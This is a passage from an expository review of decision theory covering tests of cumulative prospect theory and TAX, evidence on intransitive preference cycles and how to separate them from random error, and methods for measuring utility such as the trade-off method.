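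Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested directly whether a branch's weight depends on its rank. One of their gambles had a 40% chance of a prize X, a 30% chance of $24 and a 30% chance of $18. They raised the $24 by $5 and found how far they had to cut the $18 to leave a person indifferent. They did this both with X above $24 and with X between $18 and $24. Moving X across $24 changes the rank of the $24 branch, so under cumulative prospect theory it should change that branch's weight and therefore the size of the cut. Standard estimates of the theory implied changes of 22% to 46%, but the observed changes lay between −3% and +3%. People's answers did respond to changes in the probabilities in a way that implied a curved weighting function, so proportional weighting of probabilities could not explain the result.

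In another experiment, Bernheim and Sprenger split one event into two halves and made the prizes on the halves slightly different. They took the 1979 theory to imply that each branch has its own weight, in which case the split should raise the gamble's cash value sharply. Cumulative prospect theory implies almost no change. The cash value fell sharply. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that this reflects complexity aversion, meaning that people dislike gambles with more outcomes because such gambles are harder to understand. The number of outcomes cannot by itself explain Birnbaum's results, since his better and worse gambles have three outcomes each. Under TAX, a split can also lower a gamble's value, so a fall does not necessarily favour complexity aversion over shared attention.

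Wakker replies that changes of a few dollars were too small to make people think carefully, and that many would have ignored the prize common to both gambles. An earlier study with differences of at least €20 mostly supported rank dependence, although some weights changed when ranks did not. Bernheim and Sprenger had run a version without a common prize and obtained the same result, but Wakker considers its stakes too small as well. *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice* (Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger, 2022) raised the prizes but mostly left the differences between them small, and Wakker makes the same complaint about it.

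He also counts earlier results on splitting. Nine papers found that people mostly valued a gamble more when it had more branches, three found that they mostly valued it less, and five found both about equally often. The count ignores how large the studies were and which branch they split, but it suggests that complexity aversion is not the general rule.

Returning to separate weights would bring back the old violations of dominance. Wakker gives the example of a lottery with a 1% chance of nothing and a 1% chance of each of 99 slightly different prizes, all just above 1. Separate weights fitted to simple gambles make this lottery worth 6.9, over six times its best prize. TAX avoids that result because it takes an average, which cannot exceed its highest term. Kellen (2020) mentions TAX and an extension of decision field theory as possible replacements for cumulative prospect theory, which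 has kept its standing despite the evidence against it.

### What splitting does to a fitted utility curve

Suppose a person follows TAX exactly and has linear utility for money. A researcher asks for the cash value of an even chance of $100 or nothing, printing the gamble in one of three ways. The researcher then fits the curve u(x) = x^b to the answer. The curve is a straight line when b = 1. When b is smaller, each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, and when b is larger, each adds more.

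| How the gamble is printed | Cash value | Fitted b, expected utility | Fitted b, rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%: $100; 50%: $0 | $33.33 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 50%: $100; 25%: $0; 25%: $0 | $22.41 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 25%: $100; 25%: $100; 50%: $0 | $41.39 | 0.79 | 1.25 |

The expected-utility column uses a weight of 0.5 for a 50% chance, so b solves (cash value/100)^b = 0.5. In all three fits, each extra dollar wrongly adds less utility than the last. The utility of $50 is 65% of the utility of $100 in the fit to the merged gamble, and 73% and 58% in the other two.

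In the last column, the researcher knows that the $100 branch has a weight of one third in the merged gamble and replaces 0.5 with 1/3, which recovers the straight line from that gamble. But under rank-dependent utility the weight stays at one third however the gamble is split, so the researcher has to attribute the changes in cash value to u. Splitting the $0 branch and splitting the $100 branch then bend the curve in opposite directions, although the person's utility for money has not changed.

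Estimates from real data also depend on the assumed model. Birnbaum and Navarrete fitted both theories to the choices and stated amounts of the same 100 students. The median value of b was 0.96 under cumulative prospect theory and 0.41 under TAX. Splitting may not explain the whole gap, because the models differ in other ways too. TAX predicted the choices better for 81 of the students, although most of the questions came from designs meant to expose failures of cumulative prospect theory. The curvature was uncertain even under TAX, because fixing b at 1 made the fit only slightly worse.

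## Separating real cycles from random error, since 2006

TAX can explain event-splitting effects but not cycles. Whether a theory of choice needs to explain cycles depends on how many of the observed cycles were random errors. Since 2006, psychologists have tried to find out in two ways. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober tested whether people's choice rates are compatible with transitive preferences that vary over time. Birnbaum and his co-authors asked people the same questions more than once and used the reversals to estimate how often they make random errors.

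### Why counting cycles misleads

A person who answers three questions by tossing a coin will produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. The two cycles are equally likely. Slips by someone with a firm ranking mostly produce one of the two cycles, as with the 1991 data. If slips are more common on some questions than on others, the imbalance can be even larger.

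Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, illustrate this with a triple from the 1991 regret experiment in which 23% of people showed the predicted cycle and nobody showed the opposite one. One model that fits the data has 23% of people with cyclic preferences and no slips. Another fits almost as well with no cyclic preferences. It assumes that 79% of people rank C over B over A, and that people slip on 1% of choices between A and B, 9% between B and C, and 31% between A and C. Of that 79%, 28% (0.99 × 0.91 × 0.31) slip only on the choice between A and C, which alone puts 22% of all participants in the predicted cycle. Fewer than one in 1,000 people with this ranking would make the two slips needed for the opposite cycle.

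We can't tell from one round of answers which of these models is right. In 1993, the economists Sopher and Gigliotti had already used unequal error rates to explain such cycles without cyclic preferences. Critics objected that they had chosen the error rates to explain the cycles away, and some of the rates exceeded 25%. The objection is fair, but assuming equal error rates is no better justified, because some choices are harder than others.

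The number of cycles is also a poor guide to how far someone's preferences are from a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine options numbered from 0 to 101 and a person who prefers higher numbers, with one exception. If she prefers option 0 to option 2, she has one cycle, which runs through option 1. If she instead prefers option 0 to option 101, she has 100 cycles, one through each option in between. In both cases, reversing that one preference would give her a consistent ranking.

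### Transitive preferences that vary over time

In 1969, Tversky tested for violations of weak stochastic transitivity, but a person can violate that condition while having transitive preferences at every moment. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, a student regularly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She always picks the one closer to where she is teaching that day. She teaches in three buildings equally often, so she has three rankings and holds each a third of the time.

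| Her ranking that day | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | yes | no | yes |

Each column contains two yeses, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. The majority choices form a cycle even though the adviser never has a cyclic preference. The same arithmetic explains Condorcet's voting paradox of 1785, in which three voters with transitive rankings produce a majority cycle.

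The triangle inequality gives a better test. Any ranking of three options agrees with at least one of the statements at the top of the table and at most two. If every choice comes from some ranking, then averaging over the rankings gives

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The adviser's rates sum to 2. The 80% cycle from the start of this subject sums to 2.4, so varying rankings alone cannot produce it. Suppose the person is sometimes in a cyclic state and never slips. Her rates would sum to 3 in the cyclic state and to at most 2 under any ranking, so the cyclic state must account for at least 40% of her choices, since 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4.

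Choice rates can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but break the triangle inequality. Suppose another adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices rank A, B, C, but his rates for choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which exceeds the inequality's limit of 2. If he always chose the closest place, he would pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

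A person who passes the triangle test may not have a single utility function. The first adviser has a different one for each building. Her choices fit a random utility model in which the three utilities vary together, but if each question were asked equally often, her Bradley–Terry scores would all be equal, as they are for the 80% cycle.

### Tversky's students again

For five gambles, 20 triangle inequalities fully describe the choice rates that varying rankings can produce. They imply, for example, that the rates for a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e and e over a cannot sum to more than 4, because every ranking disagrees with at least one of the five. In Tversky's table the sum is 4.10 for student 1 and 4.25 for students 3 and 6. But each rate comes from only 20 answers, so a student could have exceeded the limit by chance.

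Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities at once. Six of the eight students had rates that broke at least one, but the violation was statistically significant only for student 3 (p = 0.01) and borderline for student 6 (p = 0.05). Student 1 broke six inequalities, but by such small amounts that the p-value was 0.34, higher than the 0.20 for student 5, who broke only one. One clear violation among eight students picked for their cycles is weak evidence that people have truly cyclic preferences.

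Tversky's original significance tests were also flawed because they used a standard chi-square distribution, which is wrong for a hypothesis made up of inequalities when the data violate them. Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found that only one student had significantly violated even weak stochastic transitivity. A Bayesian reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson in 2005 supported Tversky, but it did not include varying rankings among the models it compared.

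To get data without the screening, Regenwetter and colleagues recruited 18 students and asked each about every pair of gambles 20 times. They used Tversky's gambles with prizes raised to 2007 prices, a set of cash gambles with equal expected values, and a set with non-cash prizes such as about 40 film rentals or 40 coffees. Each student made 818 choices, including unrelated ones that made earlier answers harder to remember. Of the 54 sets of answers, two broke the triangle inequalities significantly, which is about what chance would produce at the 5% level. However, both came from the same student and had p-values below 0.01, so that student may well have had cyclic preferences. Counting cycles would have singled out other students, because 12 sets without a significant violation contained more than 29 cyclic triples, while the two sets with significant violations contained 29 and 46.

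The test could detect large violations. In simulations with 1,000 sets of choice rates drawn at random from outside the permitted region, it rejected varying rankings 77% of the time. Those sets were spread over the whole range of possible rates, so the figure does not measure how often the test would detect someone who cycled only occasionally.

They also tested 107 sets of choice rates pooled across people, including data from the regret experiments. Twelve fell outside the permitted region, four of them significantly. They put less weight on these results, partly because some experiments let people go back and change their answers.

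### What pooled rates can hide

The triangle inequality can hold even when most people have cyclic preferences. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) gives the example of a group in which a third of people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, another third have the opposite cycle, and the rest rank A, B, C. Across the group, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each two times in three. These rates satisfy the triangle inequality and even strong stochastic transitivity. The same could happen within one person whose preferences change over time.

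The pooled rates for the £18, £8 and £4 triple in 1991 sum to 1.93 and so also pass the test, although 18 of the 100 people made cyclical choices.

Slips can also break the triangle inequality when nobody has cyclic preferences. If a person ranks C over B over A and slips at the rates in the earlier example (1%, 9% and 31%), the choice rates sum to 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.31 = 2.21, which is above the limit of 2. The test of varying rankings does not allow separately for slips. It also treats answers as independent draws from a fixed distribution, and Birnbaum cites experiments that contradict this. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that some mixture of cyclic preferences might explain the same data, but argue that a simpler model with only transitive rankings should stand until a better one appears.

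### Estimating slips from repeated questions

The true-and-error model uses information that choice rates leave out, namely whether the same person gives the same answer twice. Suppose a share p of people truly prefer A to B, and everyone slips on this question with probability e, which is below one half. If they answer twice in one session, the model implies

P(A both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²,

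P(B both times) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²,

P(A then B) = P(B then A) = e(1 − e).

The total rate of reversals is therefore 2e(1 − e), whatever people prefer. In an example from Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 32% of people reverse their answer, which gives e = 0.2. If 4% of people chose A both times, nobody truly prefers A, because two errors in a row would produce that 4%. If 34% chose A both times, half of all the people truly prefer A.

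A test of transitivity uses three questions, each asked twice. There are eight possible patterns of preference s, six of them transitive and two cyclic, and each has an unknown share pₛ. The probability of any combination of six answers is

Σₛ pₛ × e₁^m₁(1 − e₁)^(2 − m₁) × e₂^m₂(1 − e₂)^(2 − m₂) × e₃^m₃(1 − e₃)^(2 − m₃),

where m₁ is the number of times, from zero to two, that the answers to the first question disagree with pattern s, and m₂ and m₃ do the same for the other questions. The researcher fits the shares and error rates to the frequencies of the 64 possible combinations. She then fits the model again with both cyclic shares set to zero and checks whether the fit gets significantly worse.

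The calculation works because random errors rarely produce the same cycle twice. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, someone with a transitive ranking will show a cycle that differs from it by one answer 8.1% of the time in one round, but only 0.66% of the time in both. Someone whose true preferences form a cycle will show it 73% of the time in one round and 53% of the time in both.

The model assumes that errors are independent and that people keep the same preferences throughout a short session. A "true" preference is only whatever makes a person's answers systematic in that experiment. The person might abandon it if someone pointed out a mistake, or have a different one in another setting. Regenwetter and colleagues also doubt that a theory should treat variation as error when people often choose each option about half the time.

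### Repeating the older experiments

Interest in Tversky's gambles had revived by 2006 because a new theory, the priority heuristic of Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, predicted that most people's choices among them would form a cycle. Under this heuristic, a person choosing between two gambles with the same worst outcome takes the one with the better chance of winning if the chances differ by more than about ten percentage points, and otherwise takes the one with the larger prize. In Tversky's gambles, the chances of winning differ by 4 to 8 points between gambles one or two steps apart, and by 12 to 17 points between gambles three or four steps apart. The person should therefore choose a over c and c over e for the larger prize, but e over a for the better chance of winning.

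Birnbaum and Gutierrez found no such majority. Repeated cycles were rare, and slightly more common when pie charts showed the chances without numbers, much as Tversky's discs had. Most of the people who seemed to cycle did not follow a lexicographic semiorder, because their response to a difference in one attribute depended on the other attribute.

In 2008, Birnbaum and Schmidt used repeated questions to test the regret cycles. They chose the triple that had produced the most cycles in 1991, but used dollars instead of pounds. The gambles were a 40% chance of $10 and otherwise $3 (A), a 70% chance of $7.50 and otherwise $1 (B), and $5 for certain (C). TAX can reproduce this cycle from the 1991 grids alone. Under TAX, B is worth 5.33 and A is worth 4.33 when the grid splits both into three branches. When the grid merges B's top two branches, B falls to 3.79, below C's 5.00. When it merges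 A's bottom two, A rises to 5.01, just above C. To remove this explanation, Birnbaum and Schmidt printed every gamble with the same three branches in every question.

In Fullerton, California, 313 students answered every question about this triple on a computer. In Hannover, 103 students answered on paper and also answered questions about the triple with prizes of 18, 8 and 4.

| Students and prizes | Predicted cycle: first time, second time, both | Opposite cycle: first time, second time, both | Estimated share with cyclic preferences |
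|---|---|---|---|
| Fullerton: 10, 7.50, 5 | 25, 22, 2 | 20, 27, 4 | 3% |
| Hannover: 10, 7.50, 5 | 6, 6, 3 | 7, 6, 2 | 7% |
| Hannover: 18, 8, 4 | 3, 3, 2 | 2, 0, 0 | 2% |

The 3% estimate was not significantly different from zero, while the other two were. The predicted cycle was not reliably more common than the opposite one, although regret theory requires it to be.

Correcting for slips only partly explains these low figures. Even before any correction, only 3% of the Hannover students showed the predicted cycle for the 18, 8 and 4 triple in either round, compared with 11% in Starmer and Sugden's 1998 experiment, which also used a matrix with the same columns in every question. Something else about the participants or the procedure must have differed, unless the 1998 result was partly luck. The Hannover students were paid a flat €5, so their choices had no effect on what they earned.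 They also answered on paper and could check their earlier answers, which may explain why they slipped on only 2% to 5% of questions about this triple.

### The most probable winner

In 2018, Butler and Pogrebna published results from triples of gambles designed for a different rule. A person who follows this rule chooses whichever gamble is more likely to pay more than the other, regardless of how much more.

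| Gamble | Prizes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

Lottery X pays more than lottery Y two times in three, and Y pays more than lottery Z equally often. If X and Z are drawn separately, Z pays more than X five times in nine. The rule of choosing the lottery more likely to pay more therefore implies choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Butler and Pogrebna gave 11 such triples to 100 people, asked every question twice, and reported violations of both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. More people showed the opposite cycle than the one the rule implies.

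Because he objected to those two tests, Birnbaum reanalysed the data with the true-and-error model. He rejected transitivity in eight of the 11 triples. The strongest evidence came from three triples, where he estimated that 51%, 34% and 38% of people truly had the opposite cycle. The average over all 11 was 18%. He also rejected the most-probable-winner rule, because many people had transitive preferences that the rule does not allow.

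The 51% estimate, for the triple in the table, is the least reliable of these because the model fitted that triple badly. It estimated that a further 37% of people had the cycle that the rule implies, although none of the 100 people showed that cycle in both rounds. Between the rounds, Butler and Pogrebna had asked everyone to rank the three gambles, which forces a transitive answer. In the first round 59 people showed the opposite cycle, but only 39 did in the second, and 26 showed it in both. The model fitted the other two triples well, and 12 and 17 people repeated the cycle in those. Slips would rarely produce so many repetitions, so these results are the best evidence in this literature that a substantial minority can have cyclic preferences.

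Regret theory can explain the opposite cycle only if a person compares the gambles' prizes position by position, as if the same event determined both. For example, with u(x) = x^0.4 and differences in utility raised to the power 1.3, she then prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. But Butler and Pogrebna's gambles were independent, so any prize of one could occur with any prize of the other. If she took this into account, the same kind of formula could not produce the cycle. She might have compared the prizes position by position because the display printed them that way.

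*Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) reports two later experiments that used the four triples that had produced the most cycles. In the first, 22 people answered every question 60 times over many sessions. One followed the most-probable-winner cycle, and six others cycled on at least one triple some of the time. In the second, 220 students answered every question about these triples four times.

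| Data for the four triples | People | Estimated share of cyclic preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Butler and Pogrebna, reanalysed | 100 | 44% |
| Long experiment | 22 | 14% |
| Short experiment | 220 | 3% |

The 44% is partly a result of selection, since the highest of 11 results is likely to be high partly by chance. The 3% includes about 1% for the most-probable-winner cycle and 2% for the opposite one. The 3% estimate stayed the same when Birnbaum gave each question two error rates, one for people who preferred each option. It is also a little more than random error would produce, since the fitted error rates implied about one repeated cycle per triple in each half of the experiment, and he observed between three and nine. He considers 3% too small to be the basis for a general theory of decision making.

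The large differences between the estimates are harder to explain. In the long experiment, several people began to cycle only after many sessions, so the short one may have ended too soon. But Butler and Pogrebna's experiment was also short and had the highest rate. Both later experiments tied the two gambles' prizes to the same marble. This should have made regret easier to feel and the gamble more likely to win easier to identify, yet cycles became rarer. Birnbaum also suggests that extra questions in the 220-person experiment disrupted a habit that the original design encouraged, because they broke the link between a wider spread of prizes and a higher expected value.

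The low rates apply only to the kinds of cycle that these experiments looked for. A 2016 experiment tested for cycles implied by prospect theory's editing step, and Birnbaum lists it among several studies that found small but significant rates. Another possible cycle involves cash. People put a higher value on a 90% chance of $96 and otherwise nothing than on a 90% chance of $96 and otherwise $12. Birnbaum notes that this happens even when researchers infer the values from choices between a gamble and cash, but not when people choose between the two gambles directly. Anyone who gave all of these answers would prefer the first gamble to an amount of cash between the two values, the cash to the second gamble, and the second gamble to the first. Researchers cannot tell from group results how many people would do this.

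### Triples built for each person

A low rate of cycles could also mean that the researchers chose the wrong prizes. Regret theory predicts a cycle only when the prizes and probabilities suit a person's utility function, so a triple that should produce a cycle in one person may not do so in another. To address this, Baillon and colleagues used the trade-off method before testing their 54 students, finding six amounts of money for each student, x₀ to x₅, that were equally spaced in utility. The lowest was €20 for everyone, and the highest averaged about €90.

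They then built 14 triples from these amounts. In one of them, each column is an event with a probability of one third.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₄ | x₄ | x₂ |
| B | x₂ | x₅ | x₃ |
| C | x₃ | x₃ | x₄ |

Compared with B, A is two steps better on event 1 and one step worse on each of the other two events. A person who follows expected utility theory is indifferent, because the steps are equal. A regret-averse person chooses A, because one two-step difference outweighs two one-step differences. For the same reason, she chooses B over C and C over A. Any amount of regret aversion should therefore produce this cycle, and the same holds for the other 13 triples. Every gamble had the same number of branches, to rule out event-splitting effects.

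In their answers to a separate set of questions, 35 students showed regret aversion and 15 showed the reverse. Yet on each triple, only 0% to 9.3% of students showed the predicted cycle. Random errors cannot have hidden many more cycles. Students gave the same answer to 73% of the repeated questions in this part, which implies an error rate of about 16%. At that rate, someone whose true preferences formed the predicted cycle would still show it 59% of the time.

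Indifference does not explain the results either, because cycles in both directions together made up 5.6% to 18.6% of answers, and choosing at random would have produced 25%. The students therefore seem to have had mostly transitive preferences that neither expected utility nor regret theory captured. The general regret model predicted 49.6% of their choices correctly, no better than chance, while prospect theory predicted 55.9%.

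However, among the ten students whose attitude to regret differed clearly from neutral, those with stronger regret aversion showed more of the predicted cycles. But none of the ten cycled on more than three of the 14 triples. Errors in measuring the six amounts may have weakened the test, because slightly unequal steps could have given a student a reason to prefer one gamble.

### Consistent choices of dominated gambles

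Transitive answers can still violate dominance. In the long experiment, two of the 22 people chose a dominated gamble all 60 times, although their other 720 answers were almost perfectly consistent and transitive. All five people who violated dominance more than half the time also preferred safe gambles in their other choices. Birnbaum suspected that they had stopped comparing prizes and looked for the gamble with the smaller spread.

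He tested this on the 220 students with four simple choices between gambles. Each gamble had three equally likely prizes, and the display put the two gambles' prizes for each marble colour one above the other. The safer gamble was worse in two of the choices and better in the other two. The table separates the 89 students who usually took the sure sum in the main triples from the other 131.

| Better gamble | Worse gamble | Chose the worse one | Corrected for slips | Corrected, 89 cautious students | Corrected, other 131 |
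|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $9, $8 | $8, $8, $8 | 25% | 18% | 45% | 3% |
| $12, $12, $8 | $10, $10, $7 | 19% | 12% | 28% | 3% |
| $8, $8, $8 | $4, $4, $2 | 10% | 7% | 12% | 3% |
| $8, $8, $8 | $5, $5, $2 | 9% | 4% | 6% | 2% |

Each student faced these choices once in each half of the experiment. In the first row, 34 students chose the worse gamble both times, far more than random error would produce. Branch splitting cannot explain this, because both gambles have three branches with matching probabilities. The pattern fits a rule of choosing the safer gamble. Nearly every question in the original design paired a safer gamble with a riskier one of higher expected value, which would have encouraged this rule. The rule explains the last two rows less well, because choosing the safer gamble there would have satisfied dominance.

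No utility function that increases with money can explain choosing a certain $8 over a gamble that pays $8, $9 or $10. A researcher who saw only the main triples would not see such choices, and would credit many of the cautious students with a consistent ranking and a strong dislike of risk. Dropping the students who answered least consistently would not remove the violations. When Birnbaum kept only the more consistent of the 89, the estimated violation rate in the first two rows rose from an average of 38% to between 42% and 51%.

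## Designs for measuring people's utility

Researchers cannot stop people from misjudging probabilities or anticipating regret, but they can ask questions where these habits distort the answers less. Each design guards against only some violations, so researchers have to judge which ones matter most for the people and outcomes they are studying.

### Sure amounts and matching probabilities

The most common methods compare a gamble with a sure amount. In the certainty-equivalent method, the researcher fixes the gamble and varies the sure amount until the person is indifferent between them. In the probability-equivalent method, she fixes the sure amount and varies the chance of winning. With the bag of ten balls, she could keep three red balls and vary the cash, or keep the cash at $5 and vary the number of red balls. Under expected utility theory, the chance of winning that makes the person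 indifferent is the utility of the cash, as before.

A person's utility can be measured by asking her either which sum is as good as a given gamble, or what chance of winning would make a gamble as good as a given sum. If she has one fixed preference between each sum and each gamble, both methods must give the same utility curve, even if she weights probabilities or feels regret. But Hershey and Schoemaker found in 1985 that the two methods disagree systematically. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, cite this and several other studies in which people seemed very averse to risk when they had to state a probability. Probability weighting alone cannot explain the disagreement, because it would distort both curves in the same way. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that people also pay more attention to whatever they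 are adjusting, so someone who has to state a chance of winning thinks more about the risk and demands better odds.

Neither method can produce a cycle among gambles, because each gamble gets a single number and numbers always form a ranking. Distorted probabilities still affect the utility curve in both methods. Event-splitting effects also remain, as the repainted bag showed. The ranking may not match what people choose when they see two gambles together.

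### Choosing and pricing

A certainty equivalent is a kind of price, so preference reversals between choosing and pricing cast doubt on it as a measure of utility. In one pair of bets that Lichtenstein and Slovic used in 1971, the safer bet had a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The long shot had an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Both have an expected value of about $3.85. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003), a review, gives the results of Lichtenstein and Slovic's three experiments as percentages of all choices.

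| Payoffs and type of price | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary, selling price | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Imaginary, buying price | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Real, selling price | 32.1% | 4.8% |

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit these results as applied to economics. They suspected that people had no reason to answer carefully, so they paid one group a flat fee and let another play or sell bets for real money. In the flat-fee group, 56% of choices of the safer bet conflicted with the prices people gave, compared with 70% in the other group. Grether and Plott also suspected that people were bargaining, since sellers normally ask for more than they would accept. Asking instead for the exact sum that would leave a person indifferent barely changed the results. As Braga recounts,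 later experimenters reduced the number of reversals by telling people the expected value of each bet, but many remained.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people pricing a bet start from the prize and adjust it downwards for the risk, but not by enough. A long shot needs a much larger adjustment than a bet that nearly always wins, so people overprice long shots. On this account, people's preferences could be transitive.

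In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated intransitive choices from mispricing by also offering a sure amount between the prices a person gave two bets. Suppose a person chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the safer bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. The experimenter also asks her to choose between each bet and $5. If she takes the long shot over $5 and $5 over the safer bet, her three choices form a cycle. If she takes $5 over both bets, her choices are transitive and her price for the long shot was too high. If she takes both bets over $5, her choices are also transitive and her price for the safer bet was too low.

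Only about a tenth of the reversals were cycles, while about two thirds came from overpricing only the long shot. This is compatible with the 1989 experiment that reproduced the pattern without prices, because a small share of cycles can occur alongside a larger pricing error. The pricing error matters more for measurement because it affects certainty equivalents directly, and replacing expected utility with a theory that allows cycles would not correct it.

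### Replacing the sure amount with a gamble

People often value certainty more than expected utility theory allows. To keep this from distorting the answers, McCord and de Neufville proposed lottery equivalents in 1986. The person compares a chance q of winning x with a chance p of winning the top prize, and wins nothing otherwise. The researcher varies p until the person is indifferent. If the top prize has a utility of 1, expected utility theory gives

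q × u(x) = p, so u(x) = p/q.

Wakker and Deneffe say that this reduces the effect of distorted probabilities but does not remove it. How much it helps depends on q. Suppose a person's utility is proportional to money, so that $50 has half the utility of $100, but she weights probabilities according to Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve. The following answers would leave her indifferent.

| Option with $50 | Matching chance of $100 | Inferred utility of $50 |
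|---|---|---|
| $50 for certain | 65% | 0.65 |
| 90% chance of $50 | 37% | 0.41 |
| 50% chance of $50 | 13% | 0.26 |

The true utility is 0.50. Replacing certainty with a 90% chance reduces the error from 0.15 to 0.09, but a 50% chance raises it to 0.24, in the opposite direction. A researcher unaware of the weighting would conclude from the last row that each extra dollar gives this person more utility than the one before.

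Davidson, Suppes and Siegel tried an older approach in 1957, using only events that people considered as likely as not. They had people compare gambles on these events to find amounts equally spaced in utility. This works if people give equal weight to the two outcomes of an even chance, but in rank-dependent theories the better outcome usually gets less weight. Other researchers have used a chance of one third because the average person gives it a weight close to one third, though an individual's weight may be quite different.

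### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe found a way to make the weights cancel. The researcher chooses an event E, a starting amount x₀ and two reference amounts, H and a smaller amount L. She then finds the amount x₁ that makes the person indifferent between these options:

- x₁ if E happens, and L otherwise
- x₀ if E happens, and H otherwise

Choosing the option with x₁ means getting L instead of H if E does not happen, so x₁ − x₀ is the gain that just makes up for that loss. The researcher then puts x₁ in place of x₀ and finds the x₂ that restores indifference. She repeats this as often as she likes, keeping E, H and L the same.

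If E has probability p, expected utility theory turns the original indifference into

p × u(x₁) + (1 − p) × u(L) = p × u(x₀) + (1 − p) × u(H),

which rearranges to

u(x₁) − u(x₀) = [(1 − p)/p] × [u(H) − u(L)].

The next indifference gives the same equation with u(x₂) − u(x₁) on the left. The right-hand side is unchanged, so the two utility steps are equal. With five steps, the researcher can set u(x₀) to 0 and u(x₅) to 1, which gives the amounts in between utilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

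Neither the researcher nor the person needs to know p. Its value affects how large the amounts are, but the steps are equal for any p that stays the same throughout. E can therefore be an event such as the success of an operation. The researcher can even describe E only as something that will "probably" happen, provided the person gives that word the same weight every time.

Under rank-dependent utility, a weight W(p) replaces p and 1 − W(p) replaces 1 − p. These weights also cancel, but only if E always yields the better outcome or always yields the worse one. Starting with x₀ at or above H ensures this. If x₀ = $0, H = $50, L = $0 and E has a 50% chance, a person whose utility is linear in money, and who gives a 50% chance of the better prize a weight of 0.42, will answer $50 and then $119. The researcher would treat the steps of $50 and $69 as equal in utility and wrongly infer that her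 utility is curved.

Regret theory gives the same result by a different route. In the form with u and Q, the original indifference is

p × Q(u(x₁) − u(x₀)) = (1 − p) × Q(u(H) − u(L)).

The next equation has u(x₂) − u(x₁) inside Q on the left and the same right-hand side, so Q takes the same value for both steps. Because Q always increases, the steps must be equal, however sharply Q curves. *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory* (Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue, 2010) used this result to measure utility without assuming transitivity. In the more general version of regret theory, which has no separate u, the steps are equal only in the net advantage Φ.

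Event-splitting effects also cancel if the researcher keeps the same layout. Every question has two events, E and not-E, and each option pays different amounts on the two. Neither option gains or loses a printed branch between questions, unlike the middle gamble in the 1991 regret experiment. If listing E as one event gives it too much or too little weight, the error is the same in every question. Under Birnbaum's TAX model, two branches receive fixed shares of attention when their probabilities and ranks stay the same, so the steps are equal under that model too.

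The table shows the method applied to three people who have the same utility for money, u(x) = x^0.8, but choose in different ways. E has a 25% chance, x₀ is $20, H is $16 and L is $11. The rank-dependent person uses the 1992 weighting curve, and the regret-averse person has an exponent of 1.5, as in the earlier example.

| Person | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $20 | $37.40 | $56.60 | $77.30 |
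| Rank-dependent utility | $20 | $34.00 | $49.30 | $65.60 |
| Regret theory | $20 | $31.80 | $44.70 | $58.30 |

The amounts differ between rows, but those in each row are equally spaced in utility on the same curve. A researcher can therefore recover the curve from any row without knowing which theory the person follows.

The method still fails for some kinds of choice. A person who ignores small differences, like Tversky's employer, may overlook the gap between H and L. Baillon and colleagues show that the steps would also mean something different under the proportional difference model, in which people compare differences as fractions of the larger amount. Each step would then be the same fraction of the amount it reaches, apart from noise. In the first sequence that Bleichrodt and colleagues measured, this fraction, calculated from the average amounts, falls from 42% to 18%, which is hard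 to reconcile with the model.

### Life years and money

Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on 54 students and medical residents, who imagined having one of two diseases, without being told the exact probability of either, and choosing between two operations. With the usual operation, they would live five years if they had the first disease and six if they had the second. The new operation reduced the five years to two but gave a longer life with the second disease, and people stated how long that life would have to be for the two operations to be equally good. Their answer then replaced the six years in the next question.

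Wakker and Deneffe then used the other two methods to measure the same people's utility for years of life. Under expected utility theory, the rows for years should match, and the probabilities should be 25%, 50% and 75%.

| Measure | One quarter of the way | Half way | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off method | 11.3 years | 17.0 years | 23.1 years |
| Certainty equivalents | 10.1 years | 15.2 years | 21.4 years |
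| Matching probabilities for the trade-off amounts | 53.5% | 69.8% | 87.5% |

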